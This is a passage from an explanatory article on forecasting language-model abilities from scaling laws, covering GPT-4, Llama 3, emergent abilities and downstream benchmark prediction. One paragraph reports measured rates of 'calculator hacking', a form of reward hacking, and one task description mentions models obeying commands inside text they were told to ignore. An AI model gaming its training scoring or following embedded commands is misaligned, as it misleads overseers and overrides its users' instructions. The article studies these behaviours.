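where $E_P$ means the average over the group, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. This closely resembles loss, except that the probability is of writing a whole working program instead of predicting one token.

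Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes early progress visible. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to once in 1,000, its pass rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly show on a chart. But the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a bigger change than the fall from 0.69 to 0 when the pass rate goes from 50% to 100%. Averaging across problems also helps, because larger models occasionally did worse on individual problems.

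The method fails if a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Low pass rates are also hard to measure, since estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million attempts. OpenAI therefore used only combinations of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given many attempts.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It made its forecasts using only information from before GPT-4's training started, and registered them before training finished. But it published the forecasts together with the results, so the only public evidence of the timing is OpenAI's own statement.

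The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. The report doesn't explain why. The formula may be part of the reason, since it sets no minimum failure rate and so predicts that failures will keep falling towards zero. A few ambiguous exercises would be enough to prevent that.

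OpenAI guessed that the same power law applied to the 15 hardest problems, but it made no forecast for them and reported no separate result. GPT-4 passed 67.0% of HumanEval overall, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Even for the problems they covered, the forecasts could not have been used to calculate a score of this kind, because they were of the average logarithm of the pass rate, and different pass rates can have the same average logarithm. For example, two problems each solved 50% of the time have the same average logarithm as one solved 25% of the time and one always solved, but the ordinary average is 50% for the first pair and 62.5% for the second.

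The omitted problems matter most for safety, because a team worried about a model helping to build a weapon wants warning of abilities that smaller models lack entirely. Researchers disagree about how often such emergent abilities appear without warning, but OpenAI's method can forecast an ability only if smaller models sometimes succeed at it. The coding forecast also predicted pass rate directly from compute, without using loss. It supports the idea that an ability can follow a predictable curve, but only for one kind of task and with the hardest cases removed.

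### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 99 entries and the 11 that won prizes, including Hindsight Neglect.

In this task, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten worked examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could get the answers right just by looking at the outcome. In the bet that follows, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no, even though he won.

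Small models guessed at random on this task. Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP, models began to do worse than chance, apparently because they could now pick up the misleading pattern, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI had not published a forecast for this task, but anyone extending the trend from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Google had already seen the same reversal. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, the models scored 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3% on Hindsight Neglect, where guessing would give 50%. The largest PaLM had used only about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest, yet scores on six of the eleven winning tasks now fell and then rose as models got larger. Wei and colleagues hypothesized, but didn't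 test, that medium-sized models learn an easier "distractor task", here judging the bet by its result, and that larger ones learn to ignore it.

Trends also reversed in the other direction. One contest task told models to copy or capitalise some text and ignore any commands inside it. Models improved up to about $10^{21}$ FLOP, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. Even GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model on a set of tasks that require a model to avoid a familiar ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy".

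These comparisons are looser than OpenAI's coding forecast because they mix companies and training methods. McKenzie and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 belonged in the same series as its predecessors, and they did not know whether the version OpenAI tested on Hindsight Neglect had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Extra compute may therefore not be the only reason GPT-4 succeeded on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later found that most of the reasoning models it tested had near-perfect accuracy on it.

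### The two-step forecast for Llama 3

Meta published a more detailed capability forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Meta first trained smaller models with between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, mainly to choose the size of the largest model. It then used the best small model at each level of compute to forecast the largest model's benchmark scores.

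Meta's example is ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. Meta first fitted a line relating training compute to the model's loss on the correct answers. Then it fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve relating that loss to accuracy. A small model may assign steadily more probability to the right answer while still assigning even more to a wrong one, so its accuracy stays near chance. Once the right answer starts to rank first, accuracy climbs quickly, then levels off near 100%.

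The forecast was only slightly too low. Meta described it as extrapolating over four orders of magnitude, but the distance was a little shorter, since $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ is 3,800 times $10^{22}$. Only the step from compute to loss extrapolated that far. For the step from loss to accuracy, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Meta had trained those models on a different mix of data and with a different way of splitting text into tokens, so this step assumes that the relation between loss and accuracy holds despite these differences.

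Meta needed the older models because small ones may be on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where their scores give little indication of when the rise will start. For a new and dangerous ability, there may be no older model whose scores have already started to rise. ARC Challenge was also fairly easy to forecast, because scores were already so close to the maximum that even a rough forecast couldn't miss by many points. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on it a year earlier, and the finished Llama 3 scored 96.9%.

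Both companies' methods depend on keeping training conditions constant. OpenAI trained its small models the same way as GPT-4, and Meta used only models trained on the new data to fit the relationship between compute and loss. Both also chose a measure that changes before ordinary scores do, the log pass rate for OpenAI and the loss on correct answers for Meta. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips this intermediate measure and fits benchmark accuracy directly to compute. But someone still has to choose the test for a safety forecast, and a good fit on ARC Challenge is no reason to expect one on a test of hacking or deception.

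### Registering forecasts in advance

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* called accurate prediction of future capabilities "important for safety". OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped others would do the same. But its work on GPT-4's dangers relied on testing the model itself, and more than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave. The report names no safety decision that depended on the forecasts.

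OpenAI does not appear to have published forecasts of this kind for any later model, and it hasn't explained why. One plausible reason is commercial secrecy, since competitors could use capability forecasts to learn what was coming. Another is that forecasting became harder. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning, so a forecast for the pretrained model was nearly a forecast for the released one. That stopped being true once companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models reasoning and coding.

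OpenAI's closest equivalent is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026), which forecast misbehaviour instead of ability. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of bad behaviour. They used those rates to predict what would happen after release. The method requires a finished model, so it can't inform a decision about whether to train one. OpenAI describes the predictions as pre-registered, but the researchers changed their method after GPT-5.4's release and then fixed the predictions before looking at the results from real use.

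Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They calculated that a perfect simulation would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

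Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, has come nearer to the 2023 plan. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026) reports a pre-registered loss forecast for a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the result. Much as Meta did, Marin also forecasts scores on HumanEval and two other benchmarks in two steps, using other developers' models to get from probabilities to scores. Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before launching a second run of the same size, and that the actual loss was lower. For safety, a model that does better than forecast is more worrying than one that does worse. Each run used about 1/200 of GPT-4's estimated compute.

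Academics have registered forecasts that reached much larger models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fixed its formulas in May 2024 and later found them accurate on 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama. It predicted harder abilities mainly from a model's scores on standard benchmarks, which worked much better than predicting from compute, but those scores exist only after the model is trained. People can also register forecasts without a formula, as 421 survey respondents did for AI progress in 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Such forecasts can cover abilities that no small model yet shows, but they rest on the respondents' judgement.

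## The dispute over emergent abilities

OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 could not cover abilities that small models lack altogether. Researchers call such an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Since 2022 they have argued about how common these abilities are, and whether the jumps in performance are real or come from how people score the tests.

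### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), co-written by Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei from the 2020 scaling study, was an early description of the problem. It pointed out that loss improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities can arrive abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. With Google's program-writing models, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after improving very little over the previous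 hundredfold increase in size.

Their explanation was that any one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can shift quickly while the average over all text barely changes. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. In their experience, jumps occurred on a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare".

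"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also warns about abilities that nobody had thought to look for. Its example is predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, which it argues no language model should do. The largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm notorious for racial bias. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Accuracy rose with model size without any dramatic jump, so the ability would have surprised people only because they had no reason to test for it.

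Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictable loss makes a large model a fairly safe investment, so more companies will build them, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what those companies will be releasing. They recommended publicly funded computing for academics, more *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave before release), evaluation tools that search for unknown abilities, and experiments with new forms of oversight. Most of these measures help people find out what a finished model can do. To provide advance warning, the group could only call for research into when jumps in ability happen and whether anything precedes them.

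### The 2022 definition

Later that year, a group led by Jason Wei at Google gave emergence its standard definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". As training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The table lists some of the scales at which they found this.

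| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
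| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These numbers apply to particular model families, and another family may need more or less compute for the same ability. LaMDA, an earlier Google model, needed about $10^{23}$ FLOP to learn three-digit arithmetic, roughly four times as much as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance even though larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA, trained with more compute, did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

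GPT-3 failed at the word-meaning task even at full size. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the ordinary design and could do the task at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion, so more scale was enough without the change they had proposed.

Under this definition, an ability can appear suddenly or gradually. Steepness is also separate from predictability, since water boils suddenly but at a known temperature, and a gradual rise can be a surprise if nobody measured it. Much of the later argument is about steepness, although unpredictability matters more for safety.

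### The case that the jumps are a mirage

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford proposed that most of the jumps come from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model whose loss per token falls smoothly with size. The probability $p$ that it gives the correct token is the exponential of minus the loss, so $p$ rises smoothly too. But if an answer is $L$ tokens long and the test gives credit only when every token is right, then

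$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues knew this is false, but its curves look much like the published ones. For a ten-token answer, the formula gives the following.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens, on average | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
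| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

An increase in per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 looks like steady progress, but it raises exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers from 0.11 to 0.60. At lower per-token accuracies, progress may not show up in the test score at all. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

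Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to make each answer correct. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on strict accuracy, by an amount too small for the usual tests to detect.

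Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks that had supplied many of the claimed emergent abilities. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claims. The strength of this evidence depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump and rescored it using the probabilities it gave to the options. The jumps disappeared. They added that with 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, a few combinations will look like jumps by chance.

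"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when measured by average error. Counting only the photographs reconstructed to within a fixed error made the same networks appear to gain the ability suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters also appeared to improve suddenly when they got credit only for labelling a whole set of images correctly.

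In their limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities were probably artefacts, and they allow that real ones may exist. Some of the publicity was less careful. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the paper could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

### Why a smooth metric is not yet a forecast

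Wei's group had noticed the scoring problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. But this did not tell them at what scale the scores would start to rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it predicted the score people care about, but says he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3 later made roughly this kind of prediction for one science test, using data from older models whose scores had already started to rise.

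The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). She said Schaeffer's group had not explained how to predict which metrics would improve abruptly, or when, so she considered the abilities "still unpredictable".

Even if the $p^L$ model is right, the smooth curve underlying accuracy on a task can differ from the familiar scaling law for text. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Under the $p^L$ model, the logarithm of accuracy is $L$ times the logarithm of $p$, so the ratio of the two accuracies' logarithms gives the factor by which the loss per token fell, whatever the length of the answer. That factor is about 11. The larger version used 13.5 times as much compute, which under the 2020 scaling law lowers the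 loss on ordinary text by only 12%. Anyone forecasting performance on addition would therefore have had to measure the loss on addition separately.

Predicting an ability from gradual progress requires knowing what to measure. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergence to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. In arithmetic, the obvious equivalent of height is the number of correct digits in an answer. Barak argues that for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the work into steps that improve predictably until somebody has done the task.

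Wei's other objection is that for many tasks only the complete answer matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. Many dangers are also all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer network that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no damage, so the steep curve is the relevant one. But a skilled person could take over at the step where the model fails, and the danger would then arrive well before the model could do the whole job. A test that gives partial credit would reveal this danger when a pass-or-fail test would not, which is a good reason to follow Schaeffer's advice on metrics even if Wei is right about emergence.

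Wei also argues that changing the metric does not always remove the jump. When models transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss on the correct answer has a sharp bend.

### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, provided better evidence for jumps under continuous metrics. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 benchmarks with pretraining loss instead of with size or compute. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

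On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in English and Chinese), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily.

Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused this on the two exams. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives each option 25% scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, while a model that is certain of a random option scores 1.5 on average. The early improvement only brought the score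 down to 0.75, so the models were becoming less overconfident without getting better at identifying the correct answers. A metric can therefore improve smoothly without indicating that an ability is about to appear.

Du and colleagues proposed redefining emergence in terms of loss. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If the threshold is $\eta$ and loss depends on model size $N$ as $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, the ability appears at

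$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A developer who knew $\eta$ could calculate in advance how large a model must be to gain the ability, but Du and colleagues found $\eta$ only by training models that crossed it. Their value of 2.2 also can't be applied to another developer's models. The experiment supports the idea that loss determines capability, at least when developers keep the data and architecture fixed, but it makes it harder to believe that anyone can predict a new capability from the loss curve.

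### Chance, and jumps within a training run

Nearly all of these studies trained only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set the network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had largely failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

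The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous, loss-based measure, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They also took language models from Alibaba's Qwen family, scrambled the last layer and retrained it with 80 different seeds. With 10% MMLU questions in the training mix, the half-billion-parameter models again split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to give answers in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. Learning the format may thus explain part of the well-known jump on MMLU, but probably not all of it, because a multiple-choice reading test in Du's experiment improved from the start.

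*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause inside the network. The study used Pythia, a set of public models saved at many points during training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and with ten seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Because the answer was a single token, the $p^L$ effect could not explain the jump.

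The jump coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that control how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, and this alone recovered most of the improvement. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between random seeds. The models were tiny and the tasks simple, but they show how a sharp change in one model can be compatible with a smooth trend across many, so the two sides could both be partly right. This also makes forecasting difficult, because a company usually trains only one model of its largest size.

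### Attempts to forecast emergence

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergence easier to forecast. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some success with simpler proxy tasks, and concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

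Several groups have tried to make small models show the ability early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task, which makes performance start to rise in weaker models. By varying the amount of extra training and fitting a curve, they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the compute would beat chance. That range is smaller than the steps between PaLM's three sizes, which were about eightfold.

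The longest reach so far comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who gave the models help with the test. In one version they put part of a worked solution in the prompt. In another they blended the small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. Even models that score near zero unaided improve smoothly as the help increases, and extra help acts much like extra compute. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

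$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of compute, $H$ is the amount of help and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. They fit the three constants to small models at many levels of help, then set $H$ to zero and $C$ to the size of the large model.

For a test of grade-school maths problems, they fitted the formula to models from Marin's Delphi series trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP. A model trained with a thousand times as much compute scored 25.9%, and the formula's prediction was within 3 percentage points of that. An ordinary curve fitted to scores without hints was off by 13 points, and still off by 12 when the fit included models trained with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP. Across all the model families and tests, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

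van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use such laws to anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities. The results are a serious blow to the idea that a score of zero contains no information about the future. But the large models already existed when they made the predictions, and the method needs a correct solution or a stronger model to supply the hints. Experts could write solutions to a set of hacking exercises. They can't do so for a dangerous task that nobody has thought of.

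Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looks for warning signs inside the network during training. In 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seeds, one type of attention head formed before the models learned to continue repeated patterns. The time it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability, typically with a lead of about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, compared with 975 for the attention head. Howe then built an artificial language in which the same head was useful for something else. There, the head's formation gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. An approach like this could let a developer pause a run before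 an ability arrives, but only if someone already understands how networks implement that ability, and nobody understands this for a large model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

### Which surprises would remain

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about nearly every case, careful measurement can prevent many surprises. Testers can give partial credit, run enough attempts to detect success rates of one in a thousand, and extend the resulting curves. They would still miss abilities they never thought to test, such as Ganguli's example of predicting reoffending, and tasks nobody yet knows how to divide into steps. A new way of using a model could also surprise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models' ability to add large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step. A curve fitted to results from the older way of prompting would not have predicted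 that jump.

If Wei is right about even a few dangerous abilities, a team could run a good test for the right ability a million times and still see nothing until the ability appeared. A model's failure on the test would then be weak evidence about the next model, and the team would have to rely on hints, on signs inside the network, or on testing at short intervals as compute grows. Those intervals would need to be shorter than many past gaps in compute between commercial models. The largest version of PaLM used about eight times as much compute as the second largest, and performance on the word-meaning task went all the way from guessing to succeeding between the two.

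## Predicting benchmark scores from pretraining loss

Abilities that small models lack altogether are the hardest to forecast. On many benchmarks, though, small models already beat chance, and a developer wants to predict how much higher a larger model will score. Researchers call a formula for this prediction a *downstream scaling law* because it concerns tasks that come after pretraining. Such laws are the most direct test of the idea that loss predicts capability.

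### Chaining two curves

The usual method is the two-step one that Meta used for Llama 3, which chains a curve relating compute to loss with another relating loss $L$ to accuracy $Q$. Meta used the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, while others use the loss on ordinary text. For the step from loss to accuracy, some researchers fit a straight line and others a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

$$Q = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

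Here $b$ is the accuracy of guessing, $a + b$ is the highest accuracy a model can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and $k$ sets the steepness of the curve.

An error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted accuracy, multiplied by the slope of the accuracy curve, which is $ak/4$ at its steepest. From Gopher to Chinchilla, MMLU accuracy rose by about 1.3 points for every 0.01 nats that the estimated loss fell. At that rate, a 1% error in forecasting Chinchilla's loss would put its predicted MMLU score off by about 2.5 points. Any error in the accuracy curve comes on top of this and is hard to notice in advance, because the large model's loss is lower than any loss used to fit the curve.

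A team at Apple measured the combined effect in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted formulas to models trained with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The two-stage forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 points with a straight line and 4.7 with a logistic curve. A formula that went directly from compute to accuracy was off by only 1.5 points:

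$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled $Q$ so that random guessing scores 0. On ARC Challenge, the two-stage logistic method fitted the small models' scores better than one of the direct formulas, but predicted the larger models' scores less accurately. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

The direct formula works only under narrow conditions. The Apple team used a single training recipe with no post-training, and left out scores less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy. The team found that forecasts became reliable only above some amount of compute, which differed between benchmarks. Even under these conditions, the average error relative to the true score ranged from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a coding test. Models trained on web pages alone, without the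 usual code and mathematics, stayed at chance on coding and maths benchmarks.

### How often the method works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common well-behaved tasks are. They took the results for 46 tasks from a 2024 study led by Samir Gadre, which had found clear trends mainly by averaging over many tasks, and looked at each task separately. They counted a task as predictable if its accuracy closely followed

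$$Q = a\,e^{cL} + b.$$

With $c = 1$, $e^{L}$ is the perplexity, so accuracy would rise linearly as perplexity fell. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable in this sense. On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, changed direction, rose too noisily to be useful, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39% figure depends on which tasks Lourie and colleagues examined and how they classified them, so it does not measure the share of all abilities that can be forecast. They sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and counted a sudden rise as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate, although a logistic curve might describe it well afterwards. But they used well-known benchmarks and training datasets, so irregular results are not confined to tasks designed to make models fail.

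Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that seemingly harmless choices, such as which text is used to measure loss, can change a trend. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another public collection. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. The benchmark scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the text used to measure loss differed.

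They then compared Gadre's results with those of another project on ten tasks that both had used, measuring loss on C4 each time. Three tasks showed different trends:

| Task | Gadre's models | The other project's models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Accuracy changed direction | Accuracy rose predictably |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | A trend emerged | No trend |
| MMLU | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose, with a different shape and amount of noise |

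The projects differed in details such as model architecture and task wording, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options. The BoolQ result is less of a problem for forecasters, because the other project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend. The CommonsenseQA result is more serious, because a law that is reliable for one format of a test could fail when the format changes.

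### The probability of wrong answers

In 2023, three researchers argued that many emergent abilities were artefacts of scoring. With colleagues, they later looked for the cause of unpredictable scores on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model gets credit for a question if it gives the right option more probability than any other. The score therefore depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

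| | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Loss on the right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | Correct |
| Larger model | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong, because the probability it assigns to one particular wrong answer has risen even more.

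Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five families of models with many sizes or saved versions. For each benchmark question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the listed alternatives by rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, which had smoothed out some apparent jumps in the group's earlier work, did not restore the correlation.

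Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. But the Apple results suggest that the problem is often manageable. Within Apple's single training recipe, the average probability of the right answers and several similar measures closely matched accuracy on whole benchmarks. The fluctuations do affect individual questions, but how much they harm a forecast of the total score seems to depend on how similar the models are.

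A possible remedy is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which is somewhat encouraging. But for a given probability of the right option, a wrong option's probability could vary by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 avoided this problem because a pass rate depends on the total probability of writing a working program, not on which faulty program is most likely.

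### Models trained on the same data

The case for loss is much stronger when every model learns from the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For a given set of training data, the two followed a power law with a floor on each side:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answers}}$$

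where the two $E$ terms are irreducible losses, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Across more than 6,000 saved versions of models, changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the optimiser's settings hardly moved the curve. Nor did it move much when they replaced a Transformer with Mamba, a quite different type of network. Changing the training data moved it a great deal.

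The table gives the average losses of some of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. "Llama" in the table refers to a small Transformer built to Meta's design.

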